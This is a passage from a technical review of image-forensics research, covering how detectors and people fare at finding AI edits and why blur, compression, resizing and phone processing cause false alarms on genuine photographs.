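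The visible oddity seems to matter, not just some difference between the two instructions. The most direct evidence comes from edits where the intended oddity wasn't visible. Three experts examined 500 pairs and found it visible in 372. All nine localizers did better on the anomalous edit in those pairs, but only three did in the other 128. ObjectFormer, for instance, scored 0.22 on anomalous edits and 0.14 on plausible ones when the oddity was visible, but 0.15 and 0.19 when it wasn't.

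If localizers respond to strangeness, they may also mark unedited photographs that look odd. On 500 such photographs, with unusual perspectives or overlaps, the localizers marked between 0.4% and 12% of the pixels on average. Zhuang and colleagues don't compare these rates with those for ordinary photographs, so the oddity may not have caused the marks.

An edit's plausibility affects localizers less than the general difficulty of the task, and their maps are usually poor for both anomalous and plausible edits. FMAE had the highest average of any localizer on anomalous edits, 0.288 on ImageNet photographs, and it scored 0.273 on the plausible ones.

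### Training on changes of meaning

In *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026) study small edits that change what a viewer would understand. To choose where to edit, they hide one part of the main object at a time and have a program write a new caption. A language model then compares the captions. For example, if hiding a person's mouth changes "a smiling man" to "a man", the mouth is a good place for an edit that alters the meaning. An editing model changes the chosen region, and people remove failed edits and obvious artefacts.

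This process produced 4,899 pictures. The other 18,733 in the collection come from existing datasets or from pasting, copying and removing prominent objects, so most of the collection is closer to traditional image forgery.

TRACE, the localizer built by Tan and colleagues, works in three stages. It uses SAM3, a general segmentation model, to find meaningful objects, adds filters that respond to fine texture and noise, and then examines each candidate region together with its outline. On edits chosen for their meaning, TRACE reached an IoU of 0.847. Tan and colleagues retrained seven rival methods on the same data as TRACE, and the best of them reached 0.742.

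However, six of the seven competing methods scored higher on such edits than on the full test set. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller variety of pictures in that subset, but the comparison still gives no evidence that a change of meaning makes an edit harder to locate.

The high scores may depend heavily on shared training and test conditions. IML-ViT, a localizer in both studies, reached 0.680 on these edits after retraining. It averaged 0.13 to 0.16 on PAPE's plausible edits, which were made with editors it had not been trained on. The two studies also used different pictures, but the gap is consistent with PIXAR-7B's drops in score on unfamiliar editors.

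### Vision-language models as forensic detectors

A vision-language model can name the edited object in words, so it doesn't need a pixel map for training. *FragFake* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pictures in which one of four image editors had added or replaced an object. Without special training, GPT-4o correctly classified 81% to 82.5% of pictures as original or edited in a set that combined originals with edits made by Google's Gemini, but it named the right object in only 45% or 46% of the edits.

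Sun and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the task. On the harder version of the test, in which no target object appeared twice, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, averaged 99.4% accuracy and named the right object in 68.5% of the edits. On the easier version, it averaged 98.3% and named the right object in 77.3%. It therefore flagged many edited pictures without identifying what had changed. Inpainting Exchange suggests a possible reason, since a re-rendered background can reveal that a picture was edited but not where. Sun and colleagues didn't test pictures with restored backgrounds, so this remains a guess.

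WildAIGC-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, is a harder and more realistic test. It contains 600 generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, mostly around news events and public claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. A person checked the evidence for every label. The table gives the average results, in per cent, for three groups of detectors.

| Group | AI pictures caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
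|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 27.6 | 11.6 | 58.0 |
| Six vision-language models specialised in forensics | 38.7 | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| Eight general-purpose vision-language models | 51.9 | 5.6 | 73.1 |

General-purpose models did best, partly because they could use information outside the suspicious picture. The AI pictures included 126 from posts with captions, logos or other surrounding material. Cropping out this material reduced the share that general-purpose models caught by 12.8 percentage points on average, but raised the share that visual detectors caught by 5 points. For general-purpose models, the drop was 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, and there was almost no change where it removed neither.

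Knowledge of events also helps models detect fakes. One picture showed the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 flagged it partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. Such knowledge helps with fabricated news events, but not with edits like removing a car from an ordinary street.

### Edited pictures beside their originals

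WildAIGC-Bench also has 20 edited pictures, each paired with its original. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shop front and submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems got that pair right.

On 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with eight correct pairs, followed by Kimi K3 with seven. The best visual detector, DDA, got five, and PE-518 got none. Flipping a coin for every picture would give five correct pairs on average, but it would also flag half of genuine photographs.

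A badly placed threshold could explain some of these failures, since a detector may score the edit higher than the original but still score both below the threshold. Yu and colleagues therefore checked which picture in each pair the visual detectors scored higher. DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY each scored the edit higher in 14 of 20 pairs, and PE-518 did so in nine. Random guessing would produce at least 14 about 6% of the time, so even the best of these results is weak evidence that the detectors responded to the edits. Twenty pairs are too few to rank the detectors reliably, but the test does show that good scores on other collections don't carry over to small edits in real circulation.

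### How people miss local edits

People don't reliably make up for these failures. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 participants one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-edited. They correctly judged 71.6% of the original photographs, 63.8% of the ordinary inpainted pictures and 56.2% of the exchanged ones. For faces, accuracy was 15.5 points lower on exchanged pictures than on inpainted ones. For indoor scenes it was only 0.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to notice when the autoencoder distorts a face outside the edited region.

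People called 56.2% of the exchanged pictures edited, but only 28.4% of the originals. Their average accuracy on the two was 63.9%, compared with 55.4% for Corvi2023. They caught far more of the edits than Corvi2023 did, but also mistook far more originals for edits. The paper describes 56.2% as close to guessing, which understates how well people did because it ignores their accuracy on the originals.

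Shang and colleagues also asked ten people to classify 500 real and 500 edited pictures and draw boxes around the edits. They report that the participants caught 55.5% of the edits and that 22.2% of their alarms were correct. These figures can't both be right, because catching 55.5% of 500 edits means about 278 correct alarms, and a 22.2% rate would then require about 970 false alarms from only 500 real pictures.

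Neither study shows whether people overlooked the edit or examined it and thought it was real. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) separated these failures by tracking the eye movements of 59 people through their webcams. Each person viewed 60 pictures, some unedited and some with a replaced object. The edits were small (5% to 10% of the picture) or large (25% to 40%), and plausible or implausible. In one photograph, a cat (plausible) or a toaster (implausible) replaced a dog.

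People spent 15.5% of their viewing time on small edits and 59.5% on large ones, but small edits attracted more attention relative to their area. If the edits covered 7.5% and 32.5% of the image, the middle of each size range, people would have looked at them about 2.1 and 1.8 times as much as chance predicts. Deng's statistical model gives a much larger difference, nearly 2, which is hard to reconcile with the stated sizes, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the amount. Whether the edit was plausible had no detectable effect on attention.

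When people judged the picture, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times as high for implausible edits as for plausible ones. If people caught 40% of plausible edits, for example, they would catch about 59% of implausible ones. Among people whose gaze had reached the edit, implausibility also nearly halved the odds of calling the picture unmodified. Larger edits seemed somewhat easier to judge, but that effect was not statistically significant after Deng corrected for making 12 tests.

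The webcams were imprecise, and the main statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between pictures, although adding differences between pictures changed the estimates for judgement only slightly. People's gaze reached the edit in 1,381 (81%) of the 1,704 viewings of edited pictures and never reached it in the other 323. The analysis of response times, which used only correct answers, included 841 viewings, so people apparently looked at the edit and still gave the wrong answer in at least 540 viewings.

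## False alarms caused by benign changes

A forensic detector learns in training which traces accompany fake pictures, such as missing camera noise, and gives a high score to any picture that has them. It has no access to a photograph's history, so ordinary processing that produces these traces in a genuine photograph can cause a false alarm. Such processing can also remove the traces from an edited photograph, so that the detector misses the edit.

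The trace a detector relies on may have nothing to do with editing. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) examined Chameleon, a widely used collection of real and generated pictures from the web. All 14,863 real photographs are 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. Within Chameleon, the rule "any other width means generated" catches 99.99% of the generated pictures with no false alarms, but it would flag nearly every photograph on a phone. The detectors in the study hardly used this clue because they resize or crop every picture first, and removing it lowered their performance by less than four percentage points.

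Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from detectors of wholly generated images. Their detection rates are weak evidence about small edits, but their false alarms on genuine photographs are relevant here because many edit detectors were trained on the same kind of image.

### Blurred photographs

AEROBLADE, a detector that needs no training, passes a picture through an autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes. A generated picture has usually been through an autoencoder already, so a second pass changes it little.

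The autoencoder also changes a blurred photograph little, which makes the photograph look more like a generated picture. On the plain wall in the previous section, the autoencoder smoothed away noise of about 3 per pixel, so its copy differed from the photograph by about 3 per pixel. If a slight blur first averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, independent noise falls to about 1, and so does the difference.

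Pandey measured this effect on three collections. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary photographs. Pandey then slightly blurred and resaved genuine photographs. The table shows what percentage of these each detector flagged.

| Detector | GenImage | Chameleon | Synthbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | 48.0 | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| RIGID | 19.2 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| SimLBR | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
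| Déjà VAE-I | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Déjà VAE-I, trained without blurred photographs | 29.8 | 12.8 | 16.8 |

RIGID adds faint noise to a picture and measures how much the picture's DINOv2 features change. SimLBR learned from 162,000 generated pictures and uses the final features of DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Déjà VAE-I, Pandey's own detector, learned only from real photographs and their autoencoder copies, which served as the fake examples. The last two rows differ only in whether the training set also contained blurred photographs labelled as real. Without them, the detector could learn to classify smooth pictures as fake.

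Blur can also make detectors miss generated images. With the threshold unchanged, the same blur lowered Déjà VAE-I's detection rate on GenImage from 87.9% to 61.1%, and SimLBR's from 85.8% to 77.7%.

### Compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more heavily for the fine ones. With a rounding step of 10, a strength of 23 becomes 20 and a strength of 4 becomes 0. This rounding removes faint noise and can create faint edges where the blocks meet.

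Compression raises the "fake" score of a detector that treats lost detail as evidence of a fake. When Pandey saved real photographs at JPEG quality 75 without changing the thresholds, the Déjà VAE detectors flagged 14.9% to 18.6% of them instead of 5%. SimLBR's rate stayed between 3.7% and 5.7%.

Compression can also push the score the other way. GenImage stores its photographs as JPEG files and its generated pictures as lossless PNG files. On these files, a simple test based on the autoencoder of Kandinsky, an unrelated generator, seemed to catch 90% to 97% of the pictures from three generators that use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. When Pandey saved every picture as a JPEG, the test caught only 16% to 25%. The autoencoder had changed the original JPEG photographs more than the PNG files, so the test was partly measuring the file format. A genuine photograph saved as a PNG would have looked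 more suspicious than the same photograph saved as a JPEG.

### Resizing and cropping

Shrinking a picture weakens its noise, and enlarging it creates new pixels by mixing old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. In Pandey's tests, neither change caused many extra false alarms. With its threshold unchanged, one version of Déjà VAE flagged 6.4% of photographs after they were halved in size and 7.0% after they were enlarged by half.

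The same enlargement lowered that version's detection rate for fakes from 97.4% to 72.9%, even with a new threshold based on enlarged photographs. Shrinking images to three-quarters of their original size lowered the rate by only 2.7 points.

Cropping keeps the fine detail that shrinking removes. Pandey compared the two using photographs from Synthbuster, which are more than 4,000 pixels wide. Pandey matched each generated picture with a photograph of the same size, made by either shrinking the original or cropping it to its centre. The thresholds were again set to target a 5% false-alarm rate.

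| Detector | Generated pictures caught, shrunken photographs (%) | Generated pictures caught, cropped photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Déjà VAE-I | 84.5 | 68.2 |
| SimLBR | 80.3 | 77.9 |

Both tests used the same generated pictures. Déjà VAE-I tended to rate photographs as more fake the less they had been shrunk, so the cropped ones required a stricter threshold, and more generated pictures fell below it. Cropping the genuine photographs instead of shrinking them was enough to reverse which detector did better.

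Cropping causes a different problem for programs that compare a picture with its original. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026) tested such a program on 100 photographs with a faint adversarial pattern. The program resizes both pictures to 518 by 518 pixels, divides each into a 37-by-37 grid of tiles and compares the DINOv2 features of tiles in the same position. Its score is the 99th percentile of these differences, so it depends largely on the 14 or so most changed of the 1,369 tiles.

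This score perfectly separated the attacked photographs from copies that Hill only compressed or slightly shrunk. When the harmless copies also included stronger changes such as centre crops, the AUC fell to 0.75. Hill attributes the failure to the shift in position. If a crop keeps the middle 90% of the width and height and the program enlarges it to the original size, a detail 180 pixels from the centre moves 20 pixels outward. That is more than the 14-pixel width of a tile, so the program compares the tile with a different part of the scene. Hill doesn't give the individual scores, but an AUC of 0.75 would also result if a quarter of the harmless copies scored higher than every attacked picture and the rest scored lower.

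Comparing a single list of features for the whole picture raised the AUC to 0.989, because such a list depends less on where things are in the picture. Both comparisons need the original photograph, which a newsroom or website rarely has.

### A million phone photographs

Phone cameras automatically combine several exposures, remove noise, reduce motion blur and sharpen detail, often with neural networks. Keuper and Keuper argued in a position paper that this processing makes real photographs resemble generated ones, so detectors should raise more false alarms on phones with heavier neural processing.

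In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested the argument on photographs from the web. They started with re-LAION-5B, a huge index of online pictures, and kept large images whose metadata named one of 36 phone manufacturers. This left 1,035,208 pictures, from which further filters removed 99,809 screenshots, drawings, documents and other likely non-photographs. They tested 12 detectors on a sample of 9,115 pictures, except for DIRE, which is slow and which they ran on 738. Since every picture was supposed to be genuine, they counted every alarm as false.

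At the usual threshold of 0.5, false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 98.1%. A detector at either extreme may be giving nearly every picture the same answer, so its false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how well it detects edits.

Von Stryk and Keuper therefore set each detector's threshold so that the share of real pictures it wrongly flagged equaled the share of fakes it missed. They did this once with pictures from ProGAN, an early generator, and once with NTIRE 2026, a collection of modern generated pictures and real ones. The table shows seven of the detectors.

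| Detector | AUC, modern collection | Phone photographs flagged, threshold from ProGAN (%) | Phone photographs flagged, threshold from modern collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2 | 39.1 |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9 | 58.2 |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6 | 51.5 |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1 | 42.9 |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1 | 89.3 |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6 | 91.3 |

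UnivFD appears to raise few false alarms with the older threshold, but it detects almost none of the modern generated pictures. With the newer threshold, it detects more of them but also flags 39.1% of the phone photographs.

Part of this increase comes from the rule for choosing the threshold, which sets it where the two error rates are equal. With this rule, a detector that can't tell real from generated pictures at all will raise false alarms on about half of the real pictures in the calibration set, whether or not they came from phones. UnivFD's 39.1% and CLIP-RB's 42.9% are therefore weak evidence that phone photographs are unusually difficult. The rates of about 90% for IAPL and Effort are stronger evidence, because the rule alone would produce only about 50%.

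A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but leave the detectors nearly useless. With false alarms limited to 5% on the modern collection, none of the 12 detectors caught more than 13.5% of the generated pictures.

### Heavier processing did not cause more alarms

Von Stryk and Keuper sorted phone models by how much neural processing the manufacturers described. Phones with heavy processing caused more false alarms than phones with none for only two of the 12 detectors. Heavy processing was associated with significantly fewer false alarms for four detectors, and the other six showed no clear difference. Tiny-LaDeDa's false-alarm rate changed the most and was 49.4 percentage points lower on the heavily processed photographs.

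A plausible explanation is that some detectors treat ordinary sensor noise as a trace of generation, and newer phones remove more of that noise. Their processing would then move the score towards "real", the opposite of what Keuper and Keuper expected.

The comparison doesn't show how a detector would respond to pictures from current phones, though. All the heavily processed pictures came from phones released between 2018 and 2020, which mostly combined exposures and reduced noise by older methods. Only 212 pictures in the collection, 0.03% of those with a known release year, came from phones released in 2021 or later. Later flagship phones may add invented texture as well as remove noise, and a detector could respond to that quite differently.

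Poor light doesn't explain most of the alarms either. Von Stryk and Keuper estimated each scene's brightness from the exposure settings, which the metadata usually recorded. For ten detectors, the false-alarm rate varied by less than 8 points with brightness. AIDE was the main exception, with a rate 24.6 points higher in very low light.

Metadata can survive editing and anyone can forge it, so some of the photographs may have been edited before they reached the web. A few edited photographs would slightly inflate the false-alarm rates, but they can't account for rates near 90%. Several detectors also flagged most of the photographs in three smaller collections taken under controlled conditions.

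### Photographs rejected before any processing

A false-alarm rate that changes little under mild processing can already be high without it. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier called 2CAP that sorts pictures into four groups: straight from a camera, retouched by a generative model, locally edited, and wholly generated. 2CAP had an average F1 score of 90.6% on its main test. The team then applied mild processing to camera pictures, which should all have stayed in the camera group.

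| Processing | Accepted as camera pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5 |
| Imitation of phone processing | 62.0 |
| Resizing | 60.5 |
| Compression as on social media | 60.5 |
| High-dynamic-range toning | 59.5 |
| Noise removal | 58.5 |

Processing lowered acceptance by at most four percentage points, but 2CAP had rejected 37.5% of the photographs before any processing. It labelled 26.5% of them as locally edited.

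The classifier did worse in a further test. Li and colleagues took 100 scenes from the collection that had supplied all of 2CAP's retouched training pictures, and prepared a version of each scene for each of the four groups. The classifier recognised 99% of the retouched versions but accepted only 4% of the camera originals. It may have learned to associate the look of that collection with retouching, because it had seen only retouched pictures from it in training. Chameleon's 500-pixel width could mislead a detector in the same way.

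### Where "unedited" ends

Researchers have to decide which photographs are unedited before they can count false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper call a picture real if a camera captured a physical scene, however much the phone processed it, and fake only if a generative model created its content. Under this definition, a night photograph built from several exposures is real.

The line between a benign change and an alteration is unclear when a camera's software adds detail that the lens didn't capture. For example, a phone might photograph a distant house number that is too blurred to read, and its software might sharpen the blur into a clear 8 when the true digit is 3. The photo is of a real scene and nobody edited the file, but a neural network generated the digit. A detector that flags the picture raises a false alarm if its purpose is to find later edits, but the alarm is useful if the purpose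 is to decide whether the digit can serve as evidence.

Li and colleagues separate a picture's processing history from the truth of what it shows. Warming a portrait's colours changes its history but doesn't mislead viewers about who was there. 2CAP detected the visible effects of processing but could not reliably identify the kind of processing that produced them. When Li and colleagues used conventional software to imitate changes of colour, focus, focal length and motion blur, the classifier labelled 81.2% to 92.7% of the results as retouched by a generative model.

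An organisation using a detector must therefore decide which changes it cares about before it measures false alarms. A newspaper might accept noise removal but not a sharpened face, while a laboratory that measures colour might reject both. The same detector with the same scores would then have different false-alarm rates for the two organisations.

### Clean pictures that look like attacks

Adversarial-input detectors have the same problem, because noise and blur can change their readings much as an attack does. In the earlier example, a detector raised an alarm when the largest of 1,024 readings exceeded about 3.9, which happened in 5% of ordinary pictures.

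Suppose a photograph taken in poor light has slightly more noise, so that the standard deviation of each reading is 1.2 instead of 1. The chance that one reading exceeds the threshold rises from about 0.00005 to 0.0006, and the false-alarm rate becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.0006)^{1{,}024} \approx 0.46.$$

A 20% increase in noise thus makes false alarms about nine times as common. The false-alarm rate of a test on the average reading rises only from 5% to 8.5%. But a harmless change that raises every reading by 0.1 would set off this test 94% of the time, as often as the faint attack did. Blur lowers the largest reading. Averaging each reading with its eight neighbours reduces an attacker's spike of 6 to about 0.7, far below the threshold.

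Feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's probabilities before and after smoothing, can also raise false alarms on noisy pictures. For a grainy photograph of a dog, the classifier might give "dog" 0.50, "cat" 0.45 and everything else 0.05. Smoothing removes the grain, and the probabilities become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The differences add up to 0.60, above the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example, even though the classifier was right both times and nobody attacked the picture.

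RIGID, which detects generated images with a noise test like USAD's, wrongly flagged 16.5% to 19.5% of the blurred photographs as generated.

Judging pictures in batches doesn't prevent these false alarms. If USAD's reference pictures show sunny streets and the batch shows foggy ones, the two groups differ, so the test may raise an alarm. Larger batches make an alarm more likely because they provide more evidence of this harmless difference.

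### New appearance and new classes

Another family of detectors flags inputs that are unlike the classifier's training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Researchers distinguish covariate shift, where a known class has a new appearance, from semantic shift, where the class itself is new. A truck in fog is an example of covariate shift if the training pictures show trucks in sunshine, and a giraffe is an example of semantic shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no label for it.

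A semantic edit doesn't necessarily cause semantic shift. For a classifier with the label "car", repainting a red car blue causes at most covariate shift. Replacing the car with a giraffe causes semantic shift if "giraffe" isn't one of the classifier's labels.

A classifier may still recognise the truck in fog, so an alarm could be unnecessary. The giraffe picture should always cause an alarm because the classifier can't label it correctly.

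A detector that measures distance from the training features can easily flag a harmless change and accept an object from an unknown class. Suppose it flags any image at a distance above 2. A blurred photograph of a dog lies at distance 3 from the training pictures of dogs, while a sharp photograph of a wolf, which isn't one of the classifier's labels, lies at 1.5. The detector flags the dog, which the classifier might have labelled correctly, and accepts the wolf, which the classifier will probably label as a dog.

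*ImageNet-OOD* (2024) tested semantic shift (new classes) separately from covariate shift (changes in appearance that leave the class the same), using pictures of new classes that otherwise looked much like ImageNet's own. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and newer methods were little better than older ones at finding new classes.

Pandey's comparison of shrunken and cropped versions of the same genuine photographs shows a similar sensitivity in a forensic detector. Déjà VAE-I's detection rate differed by 16 points between the two versions. SimLBR's differed by only 2.4 points, so this sensitivity can depend heavily on the features a detector uses.

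### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many pictures are edited. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 pictures, of which 1% are edited, and its detector catches 90% of edits. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 edited pictures, but it also flags 5% of the 990,000 unedited ones, or 49,500. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 49{,}500} \approx 0.15.$$

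The table shows how this share changes with the detector and with the number of edits.

| Edited pictures (%) | Edits caught (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48 |
| 1 | 90 | 15 | 9,000 | 148,500 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 5 | 1,350 | 49,500 | 3 |

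The third row uses roughly the false-alarm rate that Pandey measured for one detector on compressed photographs. The last row uses the best detection rate that von Stryk and Keuper found on modern generated pictures when false alarms were limited to 5%.

The fourth row suggests that a detector is more useful on pictures that someone already has reason to suspect. If an insurer checks only doubtful claims, 10% of the pictures may be edited instead of 1%, and most alarms from the same detector are then correct.

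Running a second detector on the flagged pictures could help if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 correct alarms but only 2,475 of the 49,500 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if both detectors use smoothness as a sign of editing, they will tend to flag the same blurred photographs, and the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

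### Training on processed photographs

Adding processed photographs to the training set and labelling them as real can teach a detector not to treat the processing as evidence of a fake. Pandey blurred each training photograph until it had lost about as much detail as its autoencoder copy. The blurred photograph was labelled real and the copy fake, so the detector couldn't separate them by smoothness alone.

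This lowered Déjà VAE-I's false-alarm rate on blurred GenImage photographs from 29.8% to 5.0%. If all 990,000 unedited pictures in the example above were slightly blurred, it would prevent about 245,000 false alarms. But it also lowered the detection rate from 92.8% to 87.5%. For Déjà VAE-P, which examines the picture together with its copy, the false-alarm rate fell from 39.9% to 4.0% and the detection rate fell by 8.6 points.

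Pandey had less success applying the same random compression and resizing to all the training pictures, real and fake. Déjà VAE-P's detection rate on enlarged fakes rose from 72.9% to 85.3%, but its false-alarm rate on photographs enlarged by half also rose, from 7.0% to 12.8%. On Chameleon, the overall detection rate barely changed, but the rate for pictures that seemed untouched since their generation fell from 75% to 58%. Training on processed pictures therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms, and it can weaken the trace the detector relies on.

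Combining detectors that rely on different traces avoided some of these false alarms. Adding the scores of Déjà VAE-P and SimLBR raised the detection rate on GenImage to 91.5%, compared with 85.3% for SimLBR alone. This combination wrongly flagged 4.1% of blurred photographs. A combination of AEROBLADE and SimLBR, tested on a smaller set, wrongly flagged 17.4%, because AEROBLADE itself tends to flag blurred photographs.

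### Thresholds from local photographs

An organisation can also choose the threshold using genuine photographs from its own sources. Suppose a newspaper scores 1,000 unedited photographs from its photographers and flags any new picture that scores above the 50th highest. If a new genuine photograph comes from the same mixture of cameras and processing, it is equally likely to take any place among the 1,001 scores, so its chance of being flagged is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Pandey set thresholds this way, using only real photographs.

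The guarantee applies to the average over all the photographs, so the false-alarm rate can be much higher for some groups. In one of Pandey's tests, a single threshold gave Déjà VAE-I a false-alarm rate of 5.7% overall but 14.6% on the photographs that had been shrunk the least. If one of a newspaper's photographers uses an unusual camera, the newspaper could repeatedly suspect that photographer's genuine work. Separate thresholds for each source would help if the newspaper has enough genuine photographs from each.

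A local threshold also can't restore a trace that processing has removed. Pandey shrank the pictures to three-quarters of their size, compressed them and chose new thresholds from photographs processed in the same way. This kept false alarms near 5%, but the share of fakes that Déjà VAE-P caught was 19 percentage points lower than on unprocessed pictures. SimLBR caught about as many as before.

### Allowing "uncertain" as an answer

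A detector with two thresholds instead of one can label doubtful cases "uncertain". Of the nine photographs from the start of the report, the four edited ones scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five untouched ones scored 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the detector labels scores above 0.75 "edited", scores below 0.25 "unedited" and the rest "uncertain", it makes no mistakes but leaves four photographs undecided, two of them edited.

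If an editor publishes these four "uncertain" images without further checks, two of the four edits get through, whereas a single threshold of 0.5 would have missed only one. If the editor holds all four back, every edit is caught but two genuine photographs are delayed. On a website with a million pictures, a detector that answered "uncertain" for one in ten would leave 100,000 to check.

A detector could answer "uncertain" whenever a picture shows heavy compression or resizing, since its scores are less reliable on such pictures. This would prevent many false alarms on genuine photographs, but anyone could then easily avoid the answer "edited" by saving an edited picture at low quality before sending it. Checking an "uncertain" picture therefore requires evidence other than those same pixels, such as the original camera file or other photographs of the scene.
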